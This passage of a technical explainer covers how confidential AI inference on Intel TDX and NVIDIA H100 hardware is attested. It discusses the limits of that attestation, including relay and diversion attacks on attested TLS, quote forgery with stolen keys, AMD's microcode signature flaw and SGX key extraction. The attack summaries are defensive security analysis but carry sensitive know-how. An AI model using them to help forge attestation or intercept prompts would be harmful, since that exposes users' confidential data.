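Intel's Trust Authority combines both kinds of evidence in one token. It checks the TDX quote itself but forwards the GPU report to NRAS, and it issues no token if NRAS is unavailable. Its optional local verifier avoids that call but still needs NVIDIA's RIMs and revocation data. Intel's signature on the combined token is therefore not an independent check of the GPU. Each of these routes depends on data from NVIDIA, so a verifier also has to trust the company's online services.

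Services also differ in how often they attest. In an article on Blackwell, NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. In its release notes, however, it recommends attesting regularly. A GPU report made only at startup cannot contain the nonce of a client who connects a week later, so that client has to trust that the VM's software has kept the GPU in the same state.

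### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

NVIDIA has published little about how these protections work inside the GPU. In a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the design and then test it. They assigned one of the eight H100s in an AMD server to a confidential VM. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, substituted a modified encryption library to see when the closed software encrypted data, and examined shared memory from the host. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

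To test the firewall, the researchers acted as a hostile host and read the GPU's whole 16 MB register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. The other 1,042 returned nonzero values. NVIDIA says some registers have to stay open for management, but it has not documented what these do. The scan did not show that any of them exposed a user's data.

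The researchers then followed the data that crosses between the VM and the GPU. They extracted the codes for 1,588 types of driver command from NVIDIA's development kit, which let them identify the commands in their logs. They distinguished six paths:

| Path | What the host can see or change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message counts are in plaintext | Leaks activity; the host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
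| Memory transfers through the control processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than small ones | Possible leak of transfer sizes |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Unified memory, which moves data between processor and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals on the channel used for setup | Some exposure; signatures should stop altered commands |
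| Memory scrubbing, which erases freed memory | Erase commands are readable and completion signals are unprotected | Leaks activity; the host can tamper with the signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | No verdict, because the software is closed |

On the command path, the commands are encrypted, but the list of memory addresses that leads to them is not. The first entry in the list is the list's own address, so a hostile host can find the list by checking each page of memory for a number that matches the page's location. The host can then watch the queue, and a message count above one often reveals which type of command the driver sent.

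The host cannot forge an erase command on the scrubbing path, because the driver signs each one. The host could presumably fake the signal that an erasure has finished, though the researchers did not demonstrate this. NVIDIA has since added two keys for this path. One signs the commands, and the other, apparently meant for encrypting them, was still unused when the researchers looked.

None of this lets an attacker read a prompt. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system protects "bulk data, but not always the context around it", which seems a fair summary of the five paths they could examine. The CUDA path has the least public evidence, but it matters most for AI inference because it carries the prompts, the weights and the GPU's program code. The researchers saw CUDA's software fetch session keys and call encryption functions, as it should. They could not trace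 what it does with each kind of data, and they describe their account of that path as speculation.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

The firmware that enforces this is closed, and much of it never leaves the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's processors performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the patents identify different ones. They argue that this does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They also could not find out how SEC2 receives its firmware updates.

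Because the firmware is closed source, outsiders cannot use a reproducible build to check the measurements in a RIM. The developer on the forum asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply offered no way to do it. A match with the RIM shows that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, but a client has to trust that this firmware is free of flaws and backdoors.

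A valid report rules out counterfeit GPUs, altered firmware and a GPU left in debug mode, as long as the keys are secret and the signed firmware works as intended. It does not identify the VM that the GPU is serving, so a client could receive a genuine report from a GPU that will never process the client's prompt.

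## Tying the processor, the GPU and the client's connection together

An operator could take a quote from a confidential VM that uses an ordinary GPU and pair it with a report from an H100 in another building. Both would chain to the right root certificates, but the ordinary GPU would process the client's prompt. To rule this out, the client needs a link between the VM and the GPU that serves it, and it also needs one between the VM and the client's own connection.

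### Why the GPU's guarantee depends on the quote

A GPU report does not identify a VM, so software inside the VM normally provides the link by checking the VM's GPU before using it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the VM and the GPU agree on encryption keys through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The GPU signs its part of that exchange, so the host cannot substitute its own keys.

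A remote client cannot watch any of this. It has to infer it, and each step of the inference depends on the one before:

1. Intel's signing keys are secret, so a valid quote comes from a real TDX machine.
2. The measurements in the quote match the reference values, so the VM runs the approved NVIDIA driver and GPU verifier.
3. The VM runs those programs, so it sends data only to a GPU whose report has passed.
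4. NVIDIA's signing keys are secret, so a GPU whose report has passed is genuine and in confidential mode.
5. The prompt therefore goes only to a protected GPU.

An attacker who can forge quotes breaks step 1, so the later steps fail too. The attacker can run any software, write the approved measurements into a forged quote, and show the client a report from any genuine H100, all without compromising NVIDIA's keys. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with a GPU in another computer.

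The dependence is much weaker in the other direction. Someone who extracted a GPU's key could build a fake GPU that the approved software would accept, and could read whatever the VM sent it. But they would have to connect it to the client's VM, and the VM's own memory would still be isolated.

Step 3 also works only if nobody can take over the approved software once it is running. Many cloud services use Kubernetes to manage programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential VM as its most privileged user. Such an administrator could presumably bypass the GPU check without changing the measurements taken at startup. In Schambach and colleagues' design, a program must pass its own attestation before it receives any keys, and the VM's kernel blocks memory dumps.

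### Ways to bind the two kinds of evidence

A service can link the quote and the GPU report more directly, which leaves less for the client to infer. The methods differ in which substitutions they stop:

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same nonce in both | Reuse of an old quote or report | Two separate machines can sign the same nonce |
| A hash of the GPU report in REPORTDATA | Swapping the GPU report after the quote exists | Software in the VM could use a report from some other GPU |
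| Intel's composite token | Pairing the processor result from one token with the GPU result from another | Both results can be valid for unconnected machines |
| The IETF draft's binding claim | Unlinked components, if the verifier has checked the link | The claim is optional, and the hardware could change later |
| TDX Connect | Replacing the GPU or altering its traffic after the VM has accepted it | The client still learns of this only through the quote |

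A shared nonce shows that the processor's and GPU's attestation evidence is recent, but not that the two are in the same machine, because an operator can forward the client's nonce to a GPU somewhere else.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a service by Manifold Labs that runs customers' work on machines owned by anonymous providers. About every 72 minutes, another participant in the network sends each VM a new nonce. The VM collects a report from its GPUs and includes it in the caller-chosen data of a new quote, presumably as a hash, since that field holds only 64 bytes. Manifold computes each VM's expected measurement in advance and releases the key to the VM's encrypted disk only if the quote matches. This check assures the customer that honest software collected the GPU report.

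Manifold also records the VM's internet address at the first attestation and rejects later requests from any other address. Patidar and colleagues say this makes it significantly harder to copy the disk and start it on another machine. But a provider could probably route a second machine's traffic through the first one's address, because an address identifies a network connection rather than a computer.

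Intel Trust Authority issues a composite token with a single signature that covers the TDX result and the results for up to eight GPUs. However, Intel describes the two kinds of evidence as independent, and it allows the GPU and its driver to be on a remote server. The token shows that a VM and some GPUs all passed, but the client still has to rely on the software measured in the quote to know that they work together.

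Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), who work for Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The proposal is a draft, not a standard, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It mainly covers how a verifier reports its conclusions. One claim, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown", states whether all the components are provably bound to each other.

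A verifier may also leave this claim out, which fits poorly with the draft's expectation that a client will release secrets only after the verifier has established the binding. A careful client should treat "unknown" or a missing claim as a failure.

The draft requires the hardware to stay the same after setup, which means blocking any attempt to add a GPU to a running VM. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. GPUs running one model together normally do share such data, so the draft doesn't seem to fit the largest models yet. More usefully, the draft includes a claim that identifies the purpose of the GPU's evidence. GPUs can also attest to a data centre's management system, and this claim lets a client reject a result produced for that system.

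**TDX Connect** encrypts the PCIe link and lets the VM check a device before giving it direct access to protected memory. After that, the host cannot swap the device for another without the VM detecting it. This should be the strongest local link between a VM and its GPU, but NVIDIA's driver did not yet use it when Gu and colleagues studied it. Even when the driver supports it, a client will need a genuine quote to know that the VM accepted the right device.

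### What CENSUS could link on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tried to build a complete chain as an outside customer. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports tests on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and an H100. Intel's composite check did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the evidence itself:

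1. The client sends a nonce to the server in the confidential VM.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and places the nonce and a hash of the certificate in a quote.
3. The client checks the quote, opens an encrypted connection, and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. Over that connection, the client asks for GPU evidence. The server generates another nonce, checks that the GPU is ready and in full confidential mode, and returns a signed token.
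5. The client checks the token and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate connects the GPU token to the quote, since only the holder of the certificate's private key could have sent the token over that connection. But because the server chose the GPU's nonce, malicious server code could return an old token or one from another machine, and the client could not tell. The client relies on the measurements to show that the server code is not malicious.

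CENSUS could reproduce only some of those measurements. Starting from a public Ubuntu image, it exactly predicted RTMR1, which covered the kernel and its boot settings. It did not predict RTMR0, which varies more. Google's tool reproduced MRTD, but Google does not publish the source code of the virtual firmware that MRTD identifies. CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the expected hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module.

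Like the developer on NVIDIA's forum, CENSUS found that the GPU report does not cover the kernel driver. It also found a bug in Intel's Trust Authority, and advises clients to compare each token with the original quote. These results are from April 2025, so the composite check may work on Google Cloud by now.

### Putting the connection's key in the quote

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts ordinary web connections. A TLS server proves that it holds the private key for a certificate, usually one that a certificate authority has issued for its domain name. In attested TLS, the server also sends attestation evidence, and the quote contains data meant to tie that evidence to the connection.

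Some versions replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. Intel's RA-TLS does this, as does TLS-a, an IETF proposal that adds protection against old evidence. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed these protocols in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* and found that the client learns which software it has reached but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

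The redirection may do little harm if that server's TEE is intact, but it is dangerous if the attacker has broken the TEE. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), another draft, defines a diversion attack as one in which the attacker controls the network, has the attestation key of any one machine, and redirects a connection to that machine. A client that picks a provider with a well-guarded data centre can therefore have its prompts stolen through a badly guarded machine that the provider has never owned.

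Checking an ordinary certificate along with the evidence makes it harder for an outsider to divert the connection, but it doesn't help against a dishonest operator, who already holds the certificate for the service's domain. Linking the quote to a particular data centre would help more. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*, a post on Flashbots' forum, warns that one domain can have several certificates, so a client can't assume that later connections to a domain are attested because an earlier one was.

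### Relay attacks and seven binding methods

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine but receives evidence from the genuine one. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, present a formal analysis of this problem, which is separate from the work on diversion. It covers attestation that takes place during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven choices of data for the quote:

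| Data placed in the quote | Systems that used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | None named |
| An early exporter | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
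| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier version of the TLS-a draft |

All seven failed. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attack is easy. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the genuine machine and passes the resulting quote back to the client, which then encrypts its prompt for the attacker, as Sardar (2026) shows in slides for an IETF meeting.

Adding the server's public key stops this, unless the attacker has the matching private key. An attacker with that key can get a quote from the genuine machine and impersonate it in the handshake with the client. An early exporter, a value that TLS can compute before the two sides have agreed on a shared secret, adds little protection. On a first connection, an attacker can compute it from the client's opening message.

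*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes relays in which the attacker reads the request and still uses the genuine service to carry out the expected computation. For AI inference, the attacker can read the prompt while the user gets a correct answer from the right model, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

### How serious the relay attacks are

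The request procedure used in the earlier sections also puts a hash of a nonce and a public key in the quote. It is safe against relay attacks as long as the private key stays inside the VM, so the dispute is mostly about how likely that key is to leak.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, assumes that the TLS private key could leak only through physical access. Sardar and colleagues argue that it could also leak through faulty software, weak random numbers or a copied VM state. Their argument seems stronger for AI services, because the software that handles TLS keys usually shares a VM with an entire operating system. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes protecting the key with SVSM, a separate service layer inside AMD confidential VMs, but this does not directly help on Intel machines.

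The resulting vulnerability entry, CVE-2026-33697, applies to Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, but does not describe a flaw in either company's processors. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack complexity as high.

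Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison isn't very convincing because TEE.fail, which extracted Intel's signing keys, has no score. The vendors probably didn't give it one because they exclude physical attacks.

### Repairs and vendors' replies

A better binding puts in the quote a value that only the two ends of the current connection can compute. TLS can derive such a value, called an exporter, from the secret the client and server share. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine server, each with a different secret. The genuine server's quote therefore contains the wrong value for the client's connection, even if the attacker has stolen the TLS key.

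Cocos AI adopted this approach. Its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina discussed the relay findings in *TLS and TEEs*, and the company's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* announces an exporter-based design in version 0.9.0. The company calls this "Level 2" binding, which in the researchers' scheme ties the evidence to the keys that protect the handshake. Level 3 would tie it to the keys that protect the user's data. Sardar and colleagues doubt that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 by itself and recommend attesting after the handshake instead.

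In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code, and the TLS-a draft was withdrawn. In September Privasys, another developer of attested TLS software, switched to attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published two advisories about Contrast, one of them critical, and Cocos AI published two critical advisories in August. As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attacks, and that the review did not use formal methods.

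In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replies on behalf of Anjuna, a confidential computing company. Van Lare accepts the findings but argues that the flaw is in one way of binding evidence to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust is unaffected. This seems right, though Anjuna sells a product that it says avoids the problem.

The repair assumes that the quote is genuine. An attacker who can forge quotes knows the exporter value for its own connection to the client and can write that value into the forged quote.

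## What a verifier assumes when it trusts the vendors' signatures

If a quote and a GPU report both verify, then the named code is running on genuine Intel and NVIDIA hardware, provided that seven other things are true:

1. The root keys certify only genuine devices. Neither the vendors nor an intruder in their certificate systems has signed a certificate for a key that exists outside a real chip.
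2. Device keys never leave the chip. Nobody else has a copy of the PCK, of the attestation key it certifies, or of the keys inside the GPU.
3. Vendor-signed firmware has no exploitable flaw. The chips run only what the vendor signed, and the microcode, TDX module, Intel enclaves and GPU firmware all work as intended.
4. Revocation data is timely. When a key leaks, the vendor finds out, revokes the certificate and gets the news to the verifier before the thief uses the key.
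5. The reference values are right. They identify code that somebody competent has read, and that doesn't leak prompts or swap models.
6. Custody is sound. Nobody with physical access is attacking the machine.
7. The evidence belongs to this session. The machine that produced it is the one that will receive the prompt.

A client can address a few of these assumptions. A TLS exporter ties the evidence to the client's connection, and reproducible builds let outsiders check some of the reference values. The other assumptions depend on what happens in factories, data centres and the vendors' offices.

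A 2015 Intel tutorial on SGX lists, among the design's security objectives, that even a "skilled hardware attacker" should be unable to fake an attestation. If Intel had achieved this, a client would have had little reason to worry about forged quotes from a machine that an attacker physically controls. Intel now treats interposers on the memory bus as out of scope, so the client has to assume that nobody is using one.

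### Why a signature check cannot detect a stolen key

Intel's quotes use ECDSA signatures. To sign a message with hash *h*, the signer picks a random number *k*, computes a number *r* from it, and then computes

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The signature is the pair *r* and *s*. The verifier takes *h*, *r*, *s* and the public key that matches *d*, and checks whether a single equation holds between them.

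That equation doesn't depend on which computer did the arithmetic. A thief who has *d* can produce a valid pair for any *h*, including the hash of a quote full of invented measurements. The verifier can't detect the forgery by looking for unusual signatures, because a thief who picks *k* at random, as an honest machine does, gets signatures with the same distribution. Cryptographers have good reasons to think that nobody can forge an ECDSA signature without *d*, but those reasons don't establish who has *d*.

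*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone who can certify a new device key has the same power as someone who steals an existing one.

The vendors' other signatures have the same limitation. Intel's signature on a PCK certificate shows that Intel's key signed it, but not that the certified key is inside a processor. A signed revocation list has a date and a known origin, but it cannot cover a key whose theft Intel hasn't heard about. The nonce only shows that somebody with the key signed recently.

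### One leaked key among many machines

Many verifiers accept a quote from any machine that passes the checks. An attacker therefore needs the key from only one machine, which can be the least protected one.

As an illustration, suppose that a verifier accepts 1,000 machines, and that each has a 0.1% chance of losing its key over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance that every key stays secret is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one leaks is therefore about 63%. In general, for *N* machines with a probability *p* each, it is

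1 − (1 − p)^N

With the same 0.1%, 20 machines give about 2%, 100 give about 10%, and 10,000 make a leak nearly certain.

The 0.1% is an invented figure, and independence between leaks is a strong assumption. A flaw in one processor model would expose many keys at once, so leaks would probably cluster. If the risk per machine stays at 0.1%, clustering lowers the chance that at least one key leaks, but any leak would probably expose many keys.

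The illustration probably also understates the verifier's risk because it treats leaks as accidents. If a verifier accepts any genuine TDX machine in the world, an attacker can buy one and work on it for as long as needed. Once a practical way to extract keys exists, as it has since 2025, the chance that an attacker has some accepted key is close to 100%. A verifier can reduce this risk a lot by accepting only a short list of platform identifiers, because the attacker then has to reach one of those particular machines.

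According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, having several operators run the same job improves correctness but weakens confidentiality. One honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result, but the post counts each operator that holds the secret as another single point of failure.

Suppose a client sends one prompt to three machines, each with the same independent 0.1% chance of compromise. The chance that somebody can read the prompt rises to about 0.3%. An attacker has to control all three machines to pass off a false answer, and the chance of that is one in a billion. With language models, the client can catch a false answer this way only if it can compare the machines' answers, and small differences in GPU arithmetic can make that difficult.

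### Which secrets the vendors keep

An attacker can steal a device key from a server. The vendor may also have a copy of the key or be able to calculate it.

The PCK of a single-processor machine ultimately comes from the root provisioning key in the fuses. Intel's 2015 tutorial says the company "maintains a database of these keys". According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older documentation describes Intel storing them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys, in a protected data centre, but Intel no longer publishes documentation on this key. Intel probably still has the keys, since its certificate service can issue a PCK certificate for a single-processor machine without prior registration, which would be hard without them.

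Servers with several processors work differently. The processors generate shared platform keys at random when somebody first assembles and starts the machine, so Intel cannot know them in advance. The machine encrypts them so that Intel's registration service can decrypt them, and puts them in a file called the platform manifest. What Intel does next depends on how the owner registers the machine, according to Intel's guide to attestation on these servers:

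- In direct registration, the owner sends the manifest to the registration service, and Intel stores the encrypted platform keys.
- In indirect registration, the owner sends the manifest along with a request for a certificate. Intel uses the keys to produce the certificate and then discards them.

The "Cached Keys" flag in the PCK certificate shows whether Intel keeps the platform's keys, and Intel will not change that choice for the same set of keys. An owner who wants to undo direct registration would presumably have to reset the machine to generate new keys, then register again. A client can read the flag and prefer machines where it is false, but the client still has to trust that Intel discarded the keys.

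According to Intel's documentation for the service, Intel uses these keys to derive the public half of each PCK, which goes into the certificate. Calculating an elliptic-curve public key requires the private key, so Intel's systems must also be able to calculate the private PCK, at least briefly. The documentation does not state this, but if this inference is right, Intel could sign false quotes for any machine whose keys it stores, under that machine's existing certificate.

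A second fused secret, the root seal key, helps enclaves encrypt data for storage. Intel says in a support article that it removes all traces of this key from its systems after burning it into the processor. Intel's multiprocessor guide says that the platform key alone is not enough to decrypt an enclave's stored data. So on Intel's account, the secrets it keeps would let it impersonate a machine but not decrypt its stored data. Intel could not use them to decrypt a running confidential VM's memory either, because the processor generates the memory encryption keys itself.

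NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the GPU's private signing key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". That leaves open whether NVIDIA keeps a copy, but Nertney states in an earlier white paper for NVIDIA that the company does not.

| Secret | Does the vendor keep it? | What a holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Yes, according to Intel in 2015 | Derive a single-processor machine's PCK and forge its quotes |
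| Intel platform keys | Yes after direct registration, no after indirect | Derive a multiprocessor server's PCK and forge its quotes |
| Intel root seal key | No, according to Intel | Help decrypt data that enclaves have stored |
| NVIDIA device identity key | No, according to Nertney | Certify false attestation keys for that GPU |
| Certificate-signing keys | Yes, necessarily | Certify devices that do not exist |

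Outsiders cannot check any of the entries that say "no".

### What the vendors could do, or be made to do

The simplest way for a vendor to abuse this trust would be to certify a fake device. Intel could generate a key pair on an ordinary laptop and sign a PCK certificate for it, and NVIDIA could do the same for a GPU that doesn't exist. An intruder who controlled either company's signing systems could also do this. Intel could impersonate a machine whose keys it stores without issuing a new certificate.

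A vendor could also sign altered firmware. Some changes would show up in the evidence, such as a modified TDX module, which would have a different measurement. Microcode is harder to check because the quote reports it only as a security version number, which Intel chooses. Intel could presumably also sign an enclave that derives the PCK and exports it, since the processor grants access to that key largely based on who signed the enclave. NVIDIA has added firmware encryption and revocation over successive GPU generations. Both make attacks by outsiders harder, but encryption also makes it harder for outsiders to inspect what NVIDIA has signed.

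The vendors can also influence verification less visibly, through revocation data. Intel could leave a stolen key off its revocation list, or keep rating a broken platform UpToDate. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes how a caching server passes on the list of revoked PCK certificates, so every verifier that uses the cache should see the same omission. NVIDIA's OCSP service answers individual queries, so NVIDIA could in principle tell one verifier that a certificate is good and another that it isn't.

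Finally, the vendors can refuse service. Intel's registration service rejects a server if any of its processors is unrecognised or revoked. A rejected server can still run SGX but cannot attest remotely. A multiprocessor server also needs Intel's approval again after each microcode update that raises the security version, which according to Intel's guide generally happens at most twice a year. For its older EPID service, Intel required a commercial licence for any application in production. A refusal stops the inference service or leaves it unable to prove that its machines are current, but it does not reveal anyone's prompts.

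There seems to be no public evidence that Intel or NVIDIA has deliberately misused these powers, or that a government has forced either of them to. Legal compulsion is an inference from what the companies could do, which the Ritual engineer's post calls "speculative but structurally sound". The post argues that a government could obtain device keys from the chip vendor and a position on the network from the cloud company, and would need both. This is right for forged quotes, because the forger also has to get between the client and the service. The attack would work on new connections, but it would not decrypt old ones that the government had recorded, as long as the service used temporary encryption keys and deleted them.

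The post's legal example is weaker. It cites US national security letters, which include gag orders. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters demand certain customer records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need another legal basis. A closer precedent is a 2016 court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so it never settled whether a court can compel a company to sign code. A similar order to a chip vendor might be secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

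### When AMD's chips accepted other people's microcode

Vendors' mistakes are a more immediate concern than secret orders. In February 2025 Google disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a serious flaw in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode. A host administrator could load microcode that AMD had never signed, which could defeat the protection of SEV-SNP confidential VMs.

AMD's microcode updates contain the public key for checking their signature. To check that the key is AMD's, the processor hashes it and compares the result with a value stored in the chip. A secure hash function makes it infeasible to find a second key with the same hash. AMD instead used AES-CMAC, an algorithm for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret. Anyone who knows the secret can construct different inputs that give the same result.

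Many generations of AMD chips shared one secret, and Google's researchers found that it was an example value from a published US government standard. This let them construct their own signing key with the right hash and use it to sign any microcode, which the processor would then accept. In their demonstration, they made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

The fault was in the chip's own signature check, which no remote client can inspect. The signature algorithm was sound, and AMD's private key never leaked. Chips with the flaw had been on sale since 2017. AMD had strong commercial reasons to get the check right, but it missed the mistake, and researchers at another company found it. AMD released updates, and clients can check the attestation report for the fix. No one has reported this flaw in Intel's or NVIDIA's chips, but those chips also check firmware signatures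 with logic that outsiders mostly cannot see.

### Web certificates have public logs

Attestation depends on Intel and NVIDIA much as websites depend on certificate authorities. An authority can certify a key for any domain, and a browser that trusts the authority will accept that key. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

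The main response was Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, which use chained hashes so that nobody can delete or alter an entry unnoticed. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without proof of submission. A domain's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. In 2015 Google found this way that a Symantec subsidiary had issued one for Google's own domain, and browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

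No such log seems to exist for Intel's or NVIDIA's device certificates. Intel's service returns certificates for one platform at a time, and the requester must supply that platform's encrypted identifier or manifest. NVIDIA describes its Device Identity Services as a public web endpoint for accessing its attestation certificates. A lookup service like these lets a requester fetch a known certificate, but it doesn't commit the vendor to a complete list of the certificates it has signed.

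A certificate log would help less here than it does on the web. Google can spot a certificate for its own sites that it never requested, but nobody outside Intel knows which processors Intel has made, so outsiders couldn't tell a false device's entry from a real one. The entry would still leave permanent evidence for a later investigation, and auditors could compare the number of entries with the number of chips sold. The log would not help against a key that a thief extracted or that Intel recalculated, because the certificate in those cases is genuine and already logged.

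Browsers can also drop a bad certificate authority more easily, because its customers can buy certificates elsewhere within days. A client that drops Intel's root has to stop using every Intel machine.

### Why rely on the vendors anyway

The most common argument for trusting the vendors is that they have a lot to lose, but this deters only what people might find out about. The Ritual engineer's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, on why a cloud company would not order its staff to steal from customers: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The same should apply to Intel and NVIDIA, whose products are in nearly every data centre. A backdoor in shipped chips would involve many engineers and leave physical evidence in customers' hands. Reputation is a weaker deterrent against issuing a single false certificate, which might involve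 only a few people and, without a public log, leave no trace outside the company.

The vendors' specialisation is also some reason to trust them, because few organisations can design a processor that resists its own administrator. A client who runs anything on an Intel processor already trusts Intel not to have sabotaged it. But attestation extends this trust, because the client also relies on Intel to vouch for machines the client has never seen.

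The alternatives are not ready for large models. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but Gloria Z reports that they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Homomorphic encryption has the same problem.

Open hardware may eventually do better. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that their hardware is hard to audit, and points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips. Published designs would let outsiders look for mistakes like AMD's, but they still couldn't confirm that a factory built the chip as designed. Another idea is a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny random variations in the silicon, so the manufacturer never has to generate or store it. The Ritual engineer describes one effort to build such a signing chip as a four-year programme, and says a complete open TEE is further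 away.

How much the vendors' powers matter depends on whom the client fears. A company that fears its AI provider will read its prompts gains a good deal by relying on Intel and NVIDIA instead, since neither has much reason to help the provider cheat. A government that fears the United States gains much less, because both vendors are American. Gloria Z argues that parties to an international AI treaty probably could not accept relying only on vendors from one country. Most commercial clients have more reason to worry about firmware flaws and who has physical access to the machine than about the vendors' honesty, which is probably among their safer assumptions.

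## Breaks by software and how Intel repairs them

Several times between 2018 and 2022, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using only software that ran with the operator's privileges. Intel designed SGX to resist such software. Intel has repaired most of these flaws with updates, but an update fully protects clients only once their verifiers refuse machines that lack it, which has often taken months.

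### Data left behind inside the processor

An enclave's data is encrypted in the memory chips, but the processor must decrypt it to work on it. The decrypted data passes through caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor, and through buffers between them. Other programs use the same caches and buffers, so the processor must stop them from reading what the enclave leaves there.

This can fail because of speculative execution. To save time, a processor starts running instructions before checking that the program is allowed to run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still change what is in the cache. An attacker can detect this by timing memory accesses, because cached data arrives sooner. This kind of indirect measurement is called a side channel.

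In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used speculative execution to read the entire memory of SGX enclaves. The attack worked even if the enclave's code had no bugs and was not running. They extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and used it to convince a remote party that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX. They also warn that an attack would probably leave no trace in ordinary log files, so Intel can't count on finding out which keys have leaked.

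EPID made the damage worse because it hid which processor had signed a quote. According to the *Foreshadow* abstract, the extracted keys affected millions of devices. With DCAP, a verifier can reject one stolen key without rejecting a whole group of processors.

Intel responded by clearing the first-level cache whenever an enclave stops running, as Anjuna explains. After later attacks, it also made the processor overwrite several leaky buffers. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020) showed that these fixes were not enough. It built on the team's earlier attack, CacheOut, which pushes data from the cache into a buffer after the processor has overwritten that buffer.

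The researchers attacked Intel's production quoting enclave on a Core i9-9900K that had every available update and that Intel's attestation service rated as trusted. The quoting enclave's attestation key is stored on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that only Intel's enclaves on that processor can derive. The researchers paused the enclave while values calculated from the sealing key were in its memory. They read about 84% of those bytes correctly, then used the known relationships between the values to find and correct the errors. This let them decrypt the attestation key.

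Intel had known about the flaw since October 2019, and the first results on SGX became public on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the fix for 9 June, so for the four months in between, operators had no update they could install to stop the attack.

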